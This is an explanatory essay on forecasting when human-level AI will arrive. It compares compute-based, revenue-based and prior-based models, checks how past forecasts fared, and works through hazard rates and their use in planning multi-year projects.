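In 2023 Tom Davidson replaced the single threshold with gradual automation. AI can do some tasks long before it can do all of them, and Davidson weighted each task by what people earned for it in 2020. The model's main quantity is the effective FLOP gap, the ratio of the effective compute AI needs to do every task to the effective compute it needs to do 20% of them. Davidson's central estimate was four orders of magnitude, with another two between 1% and 20% of tasks.

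Partial automation speeds up progress by attracting investment and helping researchers improve chips and software. Davidson's requirement for full automation was 10³⁶ FLOP, about thirty times Cotra's medium-horizon figure, but his median date was still about ten years earlier than hers. Alexander gives Davidson's median as 2043, while full automation arrives in about 2040 under the model's default settings.

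Davidson's model also includes a slowdown in the growth of training compute. At first, the largest training run uses a rapidly growing share of the world's computing power, but this share stops growing at 10%. With the original settings, training compute therefore grows only about 25% a year after 2029. Growth speeds up again when AI can do about 6% of all economic tasks and 20% of AI research, because investors then see how much money advanced AI could make.

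### What the models got wrong

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025, and Alexander later applied the comparison to Cotra's report. Effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, while Davidson's settings implied about 2.5-fold. The next table shows how much each input contributed to the shortfall, in orders of magnitude.

| Input | Assumed yearly growth | Measured yearly growth | Share of the shortfall |
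|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | 3-fold | 58% |
| Length of training runs | None | 1.4-fold | 23% |
| Spending and price-performance together | 1.9-fold | 2.6-fold | 19% |

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one study of image recognition. The compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model, had halved every 16 months, or 1.7-fold progress a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate for transformative AI, expecting researchers to improve faster on a simple benchmark than on a harder problem. That adjustment accounts for about 30% of the error in the estimate. Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of task, because researchers had already found most of the easy improvements in image recognition. Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the least researched of the model's four main inputs.

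The corrected figure is uncertain too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates for language models, in which the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months. That is 2.8-fold to fourfold progress a year, far below Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold. The figure for run length may instead be too high, because Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer around 2027. Without longer runs, growth in effective compute would fall from 10.7-fold to 7.6-fold.

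Crox also lowered the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. He judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks and put their effective compute at 10²⁷ FLOP. On Davidson's scale, full automation would take 5.3 orders of magnitude more.

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth | Late 2034 |
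| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox's average date across several scenarios was 2030. Alexander quotes this date as the result of using Epoch AI's growth rates, but in Davidson's model those rates alone move the date only to 2034. The lower compute requirement, which depends on the guess of 2.5%, moves it further. Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible. His aggressive scenario used 10% and had AI automating all tasks by the end of 2026, which will not happen. His conservative scenario used 1% and slower growth, and gave about 2035.

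Crox expected limits on finance to slow compute growth from fourfold a year to 2.5-fold by about 2030, when data centres for training and serving a frontier model would cost close to $1 trillion. GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, also combines a brain-based compute requirement with automation. With its median settings it gives 2034, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

### Dating the anchors with and without a slowdown

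Cotra's requirements can still be useful with better growth rates. The distance to each one is

distance = log₁₀ (requirement ÷ present effective compute)

and dividing it by the yearly growth of effective compute, in orders of magnitude, gives the number of years. Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. Five years of threefold algorithmic progress make that equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with the methods of 2020, already twelve times the lifetime anchor's median.

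The next table starts from Grok 4. In the slowdown, compute grows fourfold a year through 2028, 1.7-fold in 2029 and 1.4-fold a year from 2030. The last column assumes, as Whitfill and colleagues do, that algorithmic progress slows in proportion with compute growth. No column includes a lag or a speed-up from AI research.

| Anchor | Orders of magnitude left | Compute keeps quadrupling | Compute slows, methods do not | Both slow |
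|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 2.9 | Early 2028 | Early 2028 | Early 2028 |
| Genome | 3.9 | Early 2029 | Early 2029 | Spring 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 5.4 | Mid-2030 | Mid-2031 | Summer 2034 |
| Long horizon | 7.9 | Late 2032 | Mid-2035 | Early 2044 |
| Evolution | 11.9 | Mid-2036 | Late 2041 | 2059 |

While growth continues, the choice between horizons hardly matters because, as Alexander argues, fast exponential growth soon covers the difference. Moving from the medium to the long horizon then adds only 2.3 years. If compute and methods both slow, the same move adds almost ten years. A forecaster who expects a compute slowdown therefore needs to estimate the compute requirement much more carefully than one who doesn't.

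Alexander rules out a horizon of seconds, since AI already completes tasks that take people hours, and considers years unlikely because people can divide most projects into shorter parts. The AI Futures Project has guessed that serious self-improvement needs a horizon of a few weeks to a few months. That is the lower part of Cotra's long-horizon range. But METR's horizon is the length of task a finished model can complete, while Cotra's is how long training has to wait for feedback. A model trained only on short tasks might still be able to do long ones.

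Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach. He doubted that the brain's computation is a good guide to what machines that work differently would need, and he expected researchers to find new methods long before 2050 if the existing ones were too slow. Alexander replies that progress so far has come from existing methods, though Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates. Some critics count the reasoning models of 2024 as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind.

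Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that Cotra's forecast was too confident because it used a probability distribution for the compute requirement but single values for the growth of price-performance and algorithmic efficiency. The forecast gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

### Erdil's argument from revenue

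*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) estimates how much AI would earn instead of how much compute it would need. AI that could do all the work that people can do remotely should earn about as much as those people do. Labour receives about 60% of American GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or roughly $7.4 trillion a year. Erdil multiplies this by four to cover the whole world, which gives about $30 trillion, then lowers it to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs.

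Erdil then extrapolated Nvidia's revenue, which includes spending by most buyers of AI chips. If it grew exponentially at a steady rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years, around 2032. But since early 2023 the company's annualised revenue had risen by about $20 billion every quarter, and at that pace it would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion. Erdil considered this far too pessimistic and chose a path in between, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. His median estimate for the automation of remote work was about 20 years, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten.

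A simplified version shows how sensitive the date is to the slowdown. Nvidia's annualised revenue at the start of 2025, about $160 billion, needed seven doublings to reach the threshold. Suppose that the first takes a year and that the growth rate then falls by a fraction *f* with each doubling. With *r* = 1 ÷ (1 − *f*), the total is

years = (*r*⁷ − 1) ÷ (*r* − 1)

| Fall in growth rate per doubling | Years to $20 trillion |
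|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 15 |
| 30% | 26 |

A mild slowdown relative to the exponential trend adds only a few years to timelines, though Erdil wrote that any slowdown would lead to multi-decade timelines. His best evidence for a strong slowdown is the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and has at most quadrupled since 2000, after inflation.

AI revenue growth has not slowed in this way so far. The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic doubled about every five and a half months in 2025 and every four months from January to August 2026. By Erdil's rule, the doubling time should have more than doubled over that period. But OpenAI's revenue has since levelled off, and Goldman's forecast for capital expenditure implies a sharper slowdown by 2028 than Erdil assumed.

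Erdil also noted that AI earned only about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent, roughly the same as world output per person, and that this figure had not risen since ChatGPT's release. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were earning about $11,000 a year per H100-equivalent. If their compute kept quadrupling, their figure reached about $16,000 by August 2026. This suggests that more capable models have begun to earn more from the same hardware, which would make Erdil's threshold cheaper to reach.

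As a second check, Erdil expected AI to need at least as much inference compute as the people it replaces. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each brain, the human total is about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second. The AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 provided about 1.6 × 10²², or one five-hundredth as much. If the stock of AI compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will match the human total in mid-2032. If capital expenditure follows Goldman's forecast and stays flat after 2028, it will match it in about 2038. Erdil's own calculation allowed for $10 trillion of spending a year and reached ten times the human total in 20 years.

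These dates would matter less if AI could improve its own software quickly on existing chips. Erdil gave only about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold within a decade while the compute stock at most doubled. He expected experiments and real-world data to limit the speed of research, and thought a researcher's job would be about as hard to automate as remote work in general.

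### Multiplying ten conditions

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) divides the path to advanced AI into ten steps and estimates the probability of each by 2043, assuming the earlier ones succeed.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns new skills faster than people do | 40% |
| Running AI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
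| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not delay AI past 2043 | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause such a delay | 90% |
| Nor do wars | 70% |
| Nor do pandemics | 90% |
| Nor do severe depressions | 95% |

The product is only 0.4%, largely because the milestone requires AI to be doing nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. Human-level AI as defined here doesn't require robots or mass deployment, and the first system could be expensive to run. Without the steps for running cost, robots, and chips and power, the same estimates give about 9%.

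The running-cost step depends mainly on an estimate of how much computation the brain does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times Erdil's figure. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, $25 an hour covers about twelve, with a combined peak speed of 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. That is four to five orders of magnitude too little for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate, but twelve times what Erdil's requires. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected hardware to improve by at most two orders of magnitude within 15 years. To allow for error, they gave an 80% chance that AI would need between a ten-thousandth and ten thousand times as much computation as the brain.

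They also assumed that chip factories and power plants would expand much faster than in 2023. If AI needed only 100,000 silicon wafers, production would be easy, but a billion wafers would be nearly impossible to finance, especially if investors were unsure of the returns.

The usual objection is that multiplying many probabilities produces a small number almost regardless of the subject. Even if each of the ten steps were 90% likely, the product would be only 35%. The multiplication is valid if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps succeeded, but people find this hard to imagine and tend to give a figure closer to the unconditional one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI needs little compute. If it does, it is certain to be both cheap to run and easy to supply with chips, and otherwise both steps fail. Each step is 50% likely on its own, so multiplying gives 25%, but the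 true probability that both succeed is 50%. A list of required steps can also leave out other routes to the goal.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised these objections themselves. They replied that their steps are general enough to cover different routes, and that their estimates take earlier success into account. For example, they increased the probability of rapid factory construction, but also the risks of war and regulation. This answers only part of the objection, because they doubted that AI would speed up hardware progress much, and AI that had passed the first two steps could probably help with several of the others. Their list is more useful for finding conditions that a forecast has ignored than for its final figure.

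### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project estimates how much compute human-level AI needs by extrapolating from what AI can already do. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes a model with three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading company's whole programming staff. In the second, AI improves at research taste until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, AI does all the research, and progress accelerates if its research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

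The original model derived the requirement for an Automated Coder from the time horizon that the forecaster thought would count as full automation. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo lowered his required horizon at 80% reliability from three years to one. That change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months if horizons double every four months, as he estimated at the time.

By August 2026 the project had added two other anchors. The one its forecasters trust most is the coding speed-up, or how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. If the speed-up minus one grows exponentially, then

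months = doubling time × log₂ [(target − 1) ÷ (present − 1)]

Kokotajlo's central estimates were a speed-up of two at that point, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These estimates put the target 21 months later, in spring 2028. If the true speed-up were only 1.04, roughly the lowest value he considered plausible, the date would be spring 2030. A doubling time of 3.5 months, closer to what surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, would give late 2027.

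The third anchor is the leading AI company's revenue, which has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecaster guesses how much revenue a company would have when it reached the milestone, and the model converts that revenue into a level of capability. Because revenue in the model depends on capability instead of time, slower growth in compute also slows revenue. Erdil's extrapolation doesn't include this effect.

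Kokotajlo got almost the same date from all three anchors and took this as a reason for more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the same person chose the parameters for all three, and the project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously favoured values that fit their existing views.

The project expects compute growth to slow even without a crisis. If advanced AI has not arrived by 2030, it expects experiment compute to be growing about twofold a year, down from threefold, and research staff 1.5-fold, down from about twofold. One of the project's developers tested a much harsher slowdown, using Kokotajlo's parameters in a version that put the Automated Coder in 2030. Stopping all growth in training and experiment compute at the start of 2027 delayed the Automated Coder to 2039. Stopping it at the start of 2029 caused a delay of only about a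 year, to March 2031, because AI developers already had most of the compute they needed.

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, the project's April 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, mainly because the newer model assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because of faster growth in time horizons and the success of coding agents. Medians for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier.

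The forecasters adjust the model's results. In December 2025 Lifland lengthened its timelines by about a year and a half to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of data. In August 2026 the model, run with forecaster Brendan Halstead's settings, gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by the start of 2030, which he lowered to 60%. By November, all of the forecasters considered a Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 because of METR's study of Anthropic.

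### How well have recent forecasts done?

No one can yet score a forecast of human-level AI, and Sarma and colleagues call the lack of resolved forecasts a major weakness of the field. Shorter-term predictions give some evidence of forecasters' accuracy. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares about 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own, with what happened.

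Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, did worst at predicting AI progress, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated how fast progress would be. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
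| FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

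*AI 2027* was one of the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70–90% of the pace it predicted. But it underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

Todd attributes many of the early errors to doubt about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. These errors count against assuming that AI progress will soon return to its earlier pace. They don't test forecasts of a compute slowdown, because compute kept growing quickly throughout the period.

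Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Their forecasts were wrong mainly about tests with clear answers, where AI has improved fastest. These errors therefore justify a larger correction to forecasts of research and coding ability than to Erdil's forecast for all remote work.

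## Turning the forecast into a probability for each year

Someone deciding whether a plan should allow for human-level AI by 2030 needs a probability for each year, because a median date alone is little help. A forecaster can calculate these probabilities from the projected growth in effective compute and a range for how much more effective compute human-level AI requires.

### Hazard and survival

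The hazard rate for a year is the probability that human-level AI arrives in that year if it has not arrived before. The survival probability is the probability that it has not arrived by the end of the year. The two are linked by

survival at the end of a year = survival at the end of the previous year × (1 − hazard)

Seen from today, the probability of arrival in one particular year is

survival at the end of the previous year × hazard

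If the hazards in three successive years are 9%, 10% and 11%, the probability that human-level AI has not arrived by the end of the third year is 0.91 × 0.90 × 0.89 ≈ 73%, so the probability that it arrives within the three years is about 27%. Adding the hazards would give 30%, which is too high because the later hazards apply only if AI has not already arrived.

The simplest forecast uses the same hazard *h* every year, where the hazard is the chance that human-level AI arrives that year if it hasn't already. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after *n* years is then (1 − *h*)^*n*, so a 50% chance of arrival within ten years corresponds to *h* = 1 − 0.5^(1/10), or about 6.7% a year. A constant hazard suits AI badly because it doesn't account for how fast compute is growing and doesn't change as researchers keep failing.

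### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all anyone knows is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed that before the first trial every chance from 0 to 100% was equally likely. For an event that has failed to happen in *n* trials, his rule gives

hazard for the next trial = 1 ÷ (*n* + 2)

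Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. AI research began in earnest with a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by 2020 there had been 64 years of failure. The hazard for the next year was 1/66, and the survival probability to 2036 was

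65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80%,

which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Six more years without AGI bring the hazard down to 1/72, or 1.4%, and the chance by the end of 2036 to 12%.

The rule starts from an absurdly high probability. It would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Treating each month as a trial, instead of each year, raises the ten-year figure to 99%, although nothing about the research has changed. Because the starting probability is too high, the estimate is still too high after 64 failures.

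### Semi-informative priors

Davidson kept Laplace's method but replaced the starting assumption with one based on the history of technology. In this version

hazard for the next trial = 1 ÷ (γ + *n* ÷ α)

The first-trial probability is 1/γ, and α is the number of virtual successes, which sets how firmly the forecaster holds the starting estimate. Laplace's rule is the case where γ is 2 and α is 1. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) illustrates the effect of α with a first-trial probability of 1/100. After 100 failures, the probability of success on the next trial falls to 1/200 if α is 1, but only to 1/110 if α is 10. Davidson preferred values of α between 0.5 and 1.

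The first-trial probability matters most and is the hardest input to estimate. To estimate it, Davidson looked at comparable achievements. Eleven major successes of science and engineering had taken a median of 75 years, and mathematicians had resolved about one in 170 well-known conjectures each year. He settled on 1/300, with a plausible range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. At 1/300, researchers have a 25% chance of success in their first century, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%.

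A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* on the forum LessWrong called the framework useless, arguing that nobody can identify a "first trial" or give it a sensible probability. The objection is partly right, since a year of research isn't a random trial like a throw of the dice. But Davidson chose the first-trial probability to match a judgement about a much longer period, so dividing each year into twelve trials hardly changes the result. The 25% for the first century is still subjective, and reasonable people could pick a figure several times higher or lower.

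### What counts as a trial

A calendar year is an odd unit for measuring research, because AI research involved far more people and computers in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore tried two other units, which changed the answer considerably.

| One trial | Chance of AGI by 2036: low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in all the research done so far | 2% | 8% | 15% |
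| A 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The doubling from 4% to 8% comes from the growth of the field. Davidson assumed that an ordinary research field grows 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, and that AI research grows 11% a year. Each year of AI research then contains about 2.5 ordinary years' worth of trials. The 64 years of failure count as 159 trials and the 16 years to 2036 as 40, so the chance of success is

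40 ÷ (299 + 159 + 40) ≈ 8%

Davidson converted growth in compute into equivalent growth in research using the image-recognition study that Cotra also used. Over seven years, the compute needed halved about five and a half times while the total amount of AI research roughly doubled, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute. This gave a probability of 7% if the largest training run cost $100 million in 2036 and 13% if it cost $100 billion. Including estimates based on the brain and evolution raised the central figure to 15%.

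The lower spending path proved far too slow. On that path, training compute would grow by about 3.3 orders of magnitude from GPT-3 in 2020 to 2036, but it had already grown by 3.2 orders of magnitude by 2025, with Grok 4.

If each 1% increase in compute counts as a trial, the yearly hazard depends on how fast compute grows. Fivefold growth in a year amounts to 162 such increases, while 1.4-fold growth amounts to 34. Slowing from fivefold to 1.4-fold growth would therefore cut the yearly hazard by almost four fifths. If each calendar year counts as a trial instead, the same slowdown would not change the hazard.

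Davidson's overall estimate, which gives some weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible, was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. These figures are too low to use as a forecast now because the framework deliberately leaves out everything known about what AI systems can do, and that evidence has become much stronger since 2021. The framework's lasting value is the idea of counting progress in units of research or compute.

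### A worked example

Suppose human-level AI needs between 0 and 12 orders of magnitude more effective compute than developers have at the start of 2027, with every point in this range equally likely. The upper end is roughly the gap between Grok 4 and Cotra's evolution anchor.

This distribution is log-uniform, which Davidson recommends for a forecaster who is confident of an upper limit. His own formula has a long tail, so putting most of the probability below a limit concentrates it near the bottom of the range. If AGI needs at least 10²⁰ FLOP and has a 90% chance of needing no more than 10⁴⁰, the formula puts more than half of the probability below 10²³, while a log-uniform distribution over that range puts only 15% there.

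The growth rates come from *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an essay by Todd for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, updated in October 2026. It estimates that training compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, so effective compute grows 12-fold, or 1.08 orders of magnitude, a year. The example keeps this rate until the end of 2029, then lowers it to 0.35 orders of magnitude a year, equivalent to compute and methods each improving about 1.5-fold. Progress that now takes two years would then take about six. The essay expects it to take five to seven if growth in both compute and research staff slows dramatically.

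With a log-uniform requirement,

hazard = orders of magnitude gained in the year ÷ orders of magnitude left at its start

| Year | Left at the start | Gained | Hazard | Survival at the end | Survival without a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 12.00 | 1.08 | 9.0% | 91% | 91% |
| 2028 | 10.92 | 1.08 | 9.9% | 82% | 82% |
| 2029 | 9.84 | 1.08 | 11.0% | 73% | 73% |
| 2030 | 8.76 | 0.35 | 4.0% | 70% | 64% |
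| 2031 | 8.41 | 0.35 | 4.2% | 67% | 55% |
| 2032 | 8.06 | 0.35 | 4.3% | 64% | 46% |
| 2036 | 6.66 | 0.35 | 5.3% | 53% | 10% |

The median is the date when effective compute has grown by six orders of magnitude, half of the range. Developers gain 3.24 of these by the end of 2029, and the other 2.76 take 7.9 years at the slower rate, so the median is late 2037. Without a slowdown, all six would take 5.6 years, and the median would be mid-2032.

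The hazard rises slowly while growth is steady because the requirement has an upper limit. Each year without human-level AI rules out more of the range, and the requirement must lie in what is left. Under Davidson's formula, the hazard per trial falls instead, since repeated failure suggests that the problem is harder than researchers thought. A forecaster who doubts the upper limit should therefore expect a lower hazard in the 2030s than the table gives.

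### By 2030 or much later

80,000 Hours argues that human-level AI is more likely to arrive in the next five years than in the five after that, although people who are unsure of the timing often assume the two periods are about equally likely. It reasons that a breakthrough is most likely while compute and research staff are growing fastest, and that neither can keep growing at its present rate much beyond 2030. By about then, it expects that either AI will be good enough to sustain its own progress or progress will slow.

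The essay's case for a slowdown rests mainly on chips. AI already uses about half of TSMC's most advanced production capacity, well above the 5–10% that a commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* estimated in 2025. Once that share doubles, further growth would depend on new factories, which need lithography machines that only ASML makes. ASML's output might limit growth in chip production to 20% a year from 2029. If chips also improve by 30% a year, compute would grow about 50% a year.

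Staff numbers face a similar limit. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025, and the supply of talented researchers can't support tenfold growth every four years for long. 80,000 Hours expects the research workforce to keep growing easily until the end of the decade and more slowly after that.

In the worked example, the chance that human-level AI arrives in a given year, as estimated at the start of 2027, is 9% for each year through 2029 and 2.9% for each year after that. This gives a 27% chance of arrival in the first three years and a 20% chance in the following seven. The slowdown matters most if human-level AI has not arrived by the end of 2029. Half of the remaining probability then lies after mid-2042, compared with early 2034 without a slowdown.

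The essay's probabilities imply a much gentler decline. It gives very rough odds of 40% that AI with transformative effects arrives within the next few years, 30% that it arrives later but before 2036, and 30% for everything else, assuming no major pause. If the first period ends with 2029, the hazard is about 16% a year until then and 11% a year from 2030 to 2035. On these numbers, if transformative AI has not arrived before 2030, it has an even chance of arriving in the following six years. Transformative AI is not quite the same milestone as human-level AI, and Todd warns that his odds can shift by 25 percentage points from one day to the next.

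### Changing the assumptions

The sudden drop in 2030 occurs because the example assumes that the date of the slowdown is known and that its effect is immediate. In the next table, each column after the first changes one assumption and keeps the rest of the example the same.

| | Original example | Slowdown date uncertain | Progress lags by two years | AI replaces half of the lost growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
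| Hazard in 2027 | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2028 | 10% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| 2029 | 11% | 8% | 11% | 11% |
| 2030 | 4% | 7% | 12% | 8% |
| 2031 | 4% | 6% | 14% | 9% |
| 2032 | 4% | 4% | 5% | 10% |
| Survival at the end of 2032 | 64% | 64% | 52% | 55% |
| Survival at the end of 2036 | 53% | 53% | 40% | 31% |
| Median | Late 2037 | Late 2037 | September 2033 | Late 2033 |

In the uncertain-date case, the slowdown is equally likely to begin in any year from 2028 to 2032, the period that 80,000 Hours calls the moment of truth. The hazard then falls gradually instead of all at once, so no single year stands out as a deadline. The probability that human-level AI has not arrived by the end of 2032 stays the same because the effects of early and late slowdowns cancel out. Forecasters can also watch chip sales and spending and switch to the lower hazard once growth has slowed.

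A lag between the compute slowdown and its effect on AI progress matters more. If AI keeps improving at its old pace for two years after compute slows (one to three years seems reasonable), the hazard climbs to 14% in 2031 before it drops, and the median comes about four years earlier than in the original example. The drop is just as steep, but "by 2030" becomes "by about 2032".

AI that does AI research weakens the argument in a different way, by making the fall itself smaller. In the last column, AI makes up half of the growth lost after 2029, so effective compute grows by 0.715 orders of magnitude a year. The hazard dips only slightly and is back to 10% by 2032. If AI replaced all of the lost growth, the result would be the same as without a slowdown, and an accelerating software feedback loop could raise the hazard above its present level. The evidence from Anthropic makes some replacement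 likely, but nobody knows how much would continue through several years of slow growth in experiment compute.

Higher revenue could also soften the fall by keeping compute growing. 80,000 Hours calculates that if current trends continue, AI revenue could reach trillions of dollars in one to three years, enough to pay for another hundredfold increase in training compute. Chip factories and power plants might then expand faster than in the essay's main projection.

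The formulas also treat human-level AI as arriving on one date, but AI will probably match experts in some kinds of work long before others. Suppose a lenient observer would recognise human-level AI one order of magnitude of effective compute before the official threshold, and a strict observer one order after it. At the present growth rate their dates differ by less than two years, but after the slowdown by almost six. If human-level AI comes in the 2030s, people may therefore argue for years about whether it has arrived.

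The range assumed for the requirement affects the result more than any of these changes. If the remaining distance is between 0 and 6 orders of magnitude, instead of between 0 and 12, the hazard is 18% in 2027 and reaches 28% in 2029. The median falls in autumn 2029, before the slowdown. The hazard still drops sharply in 2030, to 13%, but even if human-level AI hasn't arrived by then, the new median is late 2033. The conclusion that it would arrive "much later" therefore holds only if much of the probability is many orders of magnitude away.

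The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is hard to reconcile with the wide range, which gives 9% for 2027 in the example. Someone who finds the project's reasoning convincing should put much more probability on the first few orders of magnitude than a log-uniform distribution does.

### When a year passes without arrival

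Suppose that 2027 ends without human-level AI and effective compute has grown as expected. The forecaster rules out the possibility that the first 1.08 orders of magnitude of growth were enough, and divides every remaining probability by the survival probability, 0.91. The chance of arrival by the end of 2029 falls from 27% to 20%, and the median moves from late 2037 to mid-2039. The hazards for 2028 and later don't change, because each one is already conditional on human-level AI not having arrived earlier.

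A later median after an uneventful year is therefore not evidence that the original forecast was wrong. In a similar example, Davidson's estimate for 2036 falls from 8.0% to 4.6% when he assumes that AGI has not arrived by 2025. In the version that counts calendar years, nearly all of the corresponding drop comes from having fewer years left rather than from learning that AGI is hard, because a few more years of failure are unsurprising when the first-trial probability is 1/300.

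A forecaster who gives weight to several models also has to change the weights. The rule is

new weight ∝ old weight × probability the model gave to what happened

Suppose the worked example, with its 9% hazard for 2027, and a faster model with a 50% hazard start with equal weights. If human-level AI doesn't arrive in 2027, each weight is multiplied by that model's probability of no arrival, giving 0.5 × 0.91 and 0.5 × 0.50, so the faster model's share of the total weight falls from 50% to 35%. If the faster model also gives 50% for 2028, the combined hazard for that year is 24%, compared with 30% if the weights were left unchanged.

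Davidson uses an imaginary button to show why fixed weights are inconsistent. The button either has a 50% chance of making a sound at each press or never makes one, and both possibilities are equally likely. Someone who keeps the weights at 50% expects a sound with 25% probability at every press, which implies a 58% chance of at least one sound in three presses. But they also believe there is a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound, so the chance of hearing one can't exceed 50%.

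How much to update after a year without human-level AI depends on how much effective compute grew that year. Growth of only 0.5 orders of magnitude in 2027 would rule out 4% of the range of possible compute requirements instead of 9%. The year's evidence about how close AI has come can also outweigh the fact that human-level AI hasn't arrived, as METR's study of Anthropic did for the AI Futures Project in 2026.

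## Making plans for the next five to fifteen years

Many projects help only if people finish them before human-level AI arrives. If a project matures in *L* years,

expected value = benefit if finished in time × survival probability after *L* years

The next table applies this rule to a six-year programme that trains researchers and a ten-year programme that builds an institution, such as an international inspectorate for AI. Both start in 2027, and the survival probabilities come from the worked example. The last column shows how many times larger the institution's benefit must be for the two programmes to have equal expected value.

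| Assumption | Training programme in time | Institution in time | Benefit the institution needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute slows from 2030 | 64% | 53% | 1.2 times |
| Compute slows, progress lags by two years | 52% | 40% | 1.3 times |
| Compute slows, AI replaces half of the lost growth | 55% | 31% | 1.8 times |
| No slowdown | 46% | 10% | 4.6 times |

The extra four years do little harm if compute growth slows but a great deal if it doesn't. Suppose the institution would do twice as much good as the training programme. Based on the first and last rows, building the institution is then better only if the chance of a slowdown is above about 40%.

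The range of possible compute requirements matters even more. If human-level AI needs at most six more orders of magnitude of compute, rather than at most twelve, the training programme has a 29% chance of finishing in time and the institution has a 5% chance, even with the slowdown. Under the rough odds that 80,000 Hours gives for transformative AI, a six-year plan has about a 42% chance of finishing in time and a ten-year plan has less than a 30% chance.

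Planners should count *L* until people start using the results. If a government takes two years to adopt the new researchers' proposals, the training programme is an eight-year project. But some projects keep part of their value when they finish late. If the institution would still be worth a quarter as much after human-level AI arrives, its expected value without a slowdown is about a third of the full benefit instead of a tenth.

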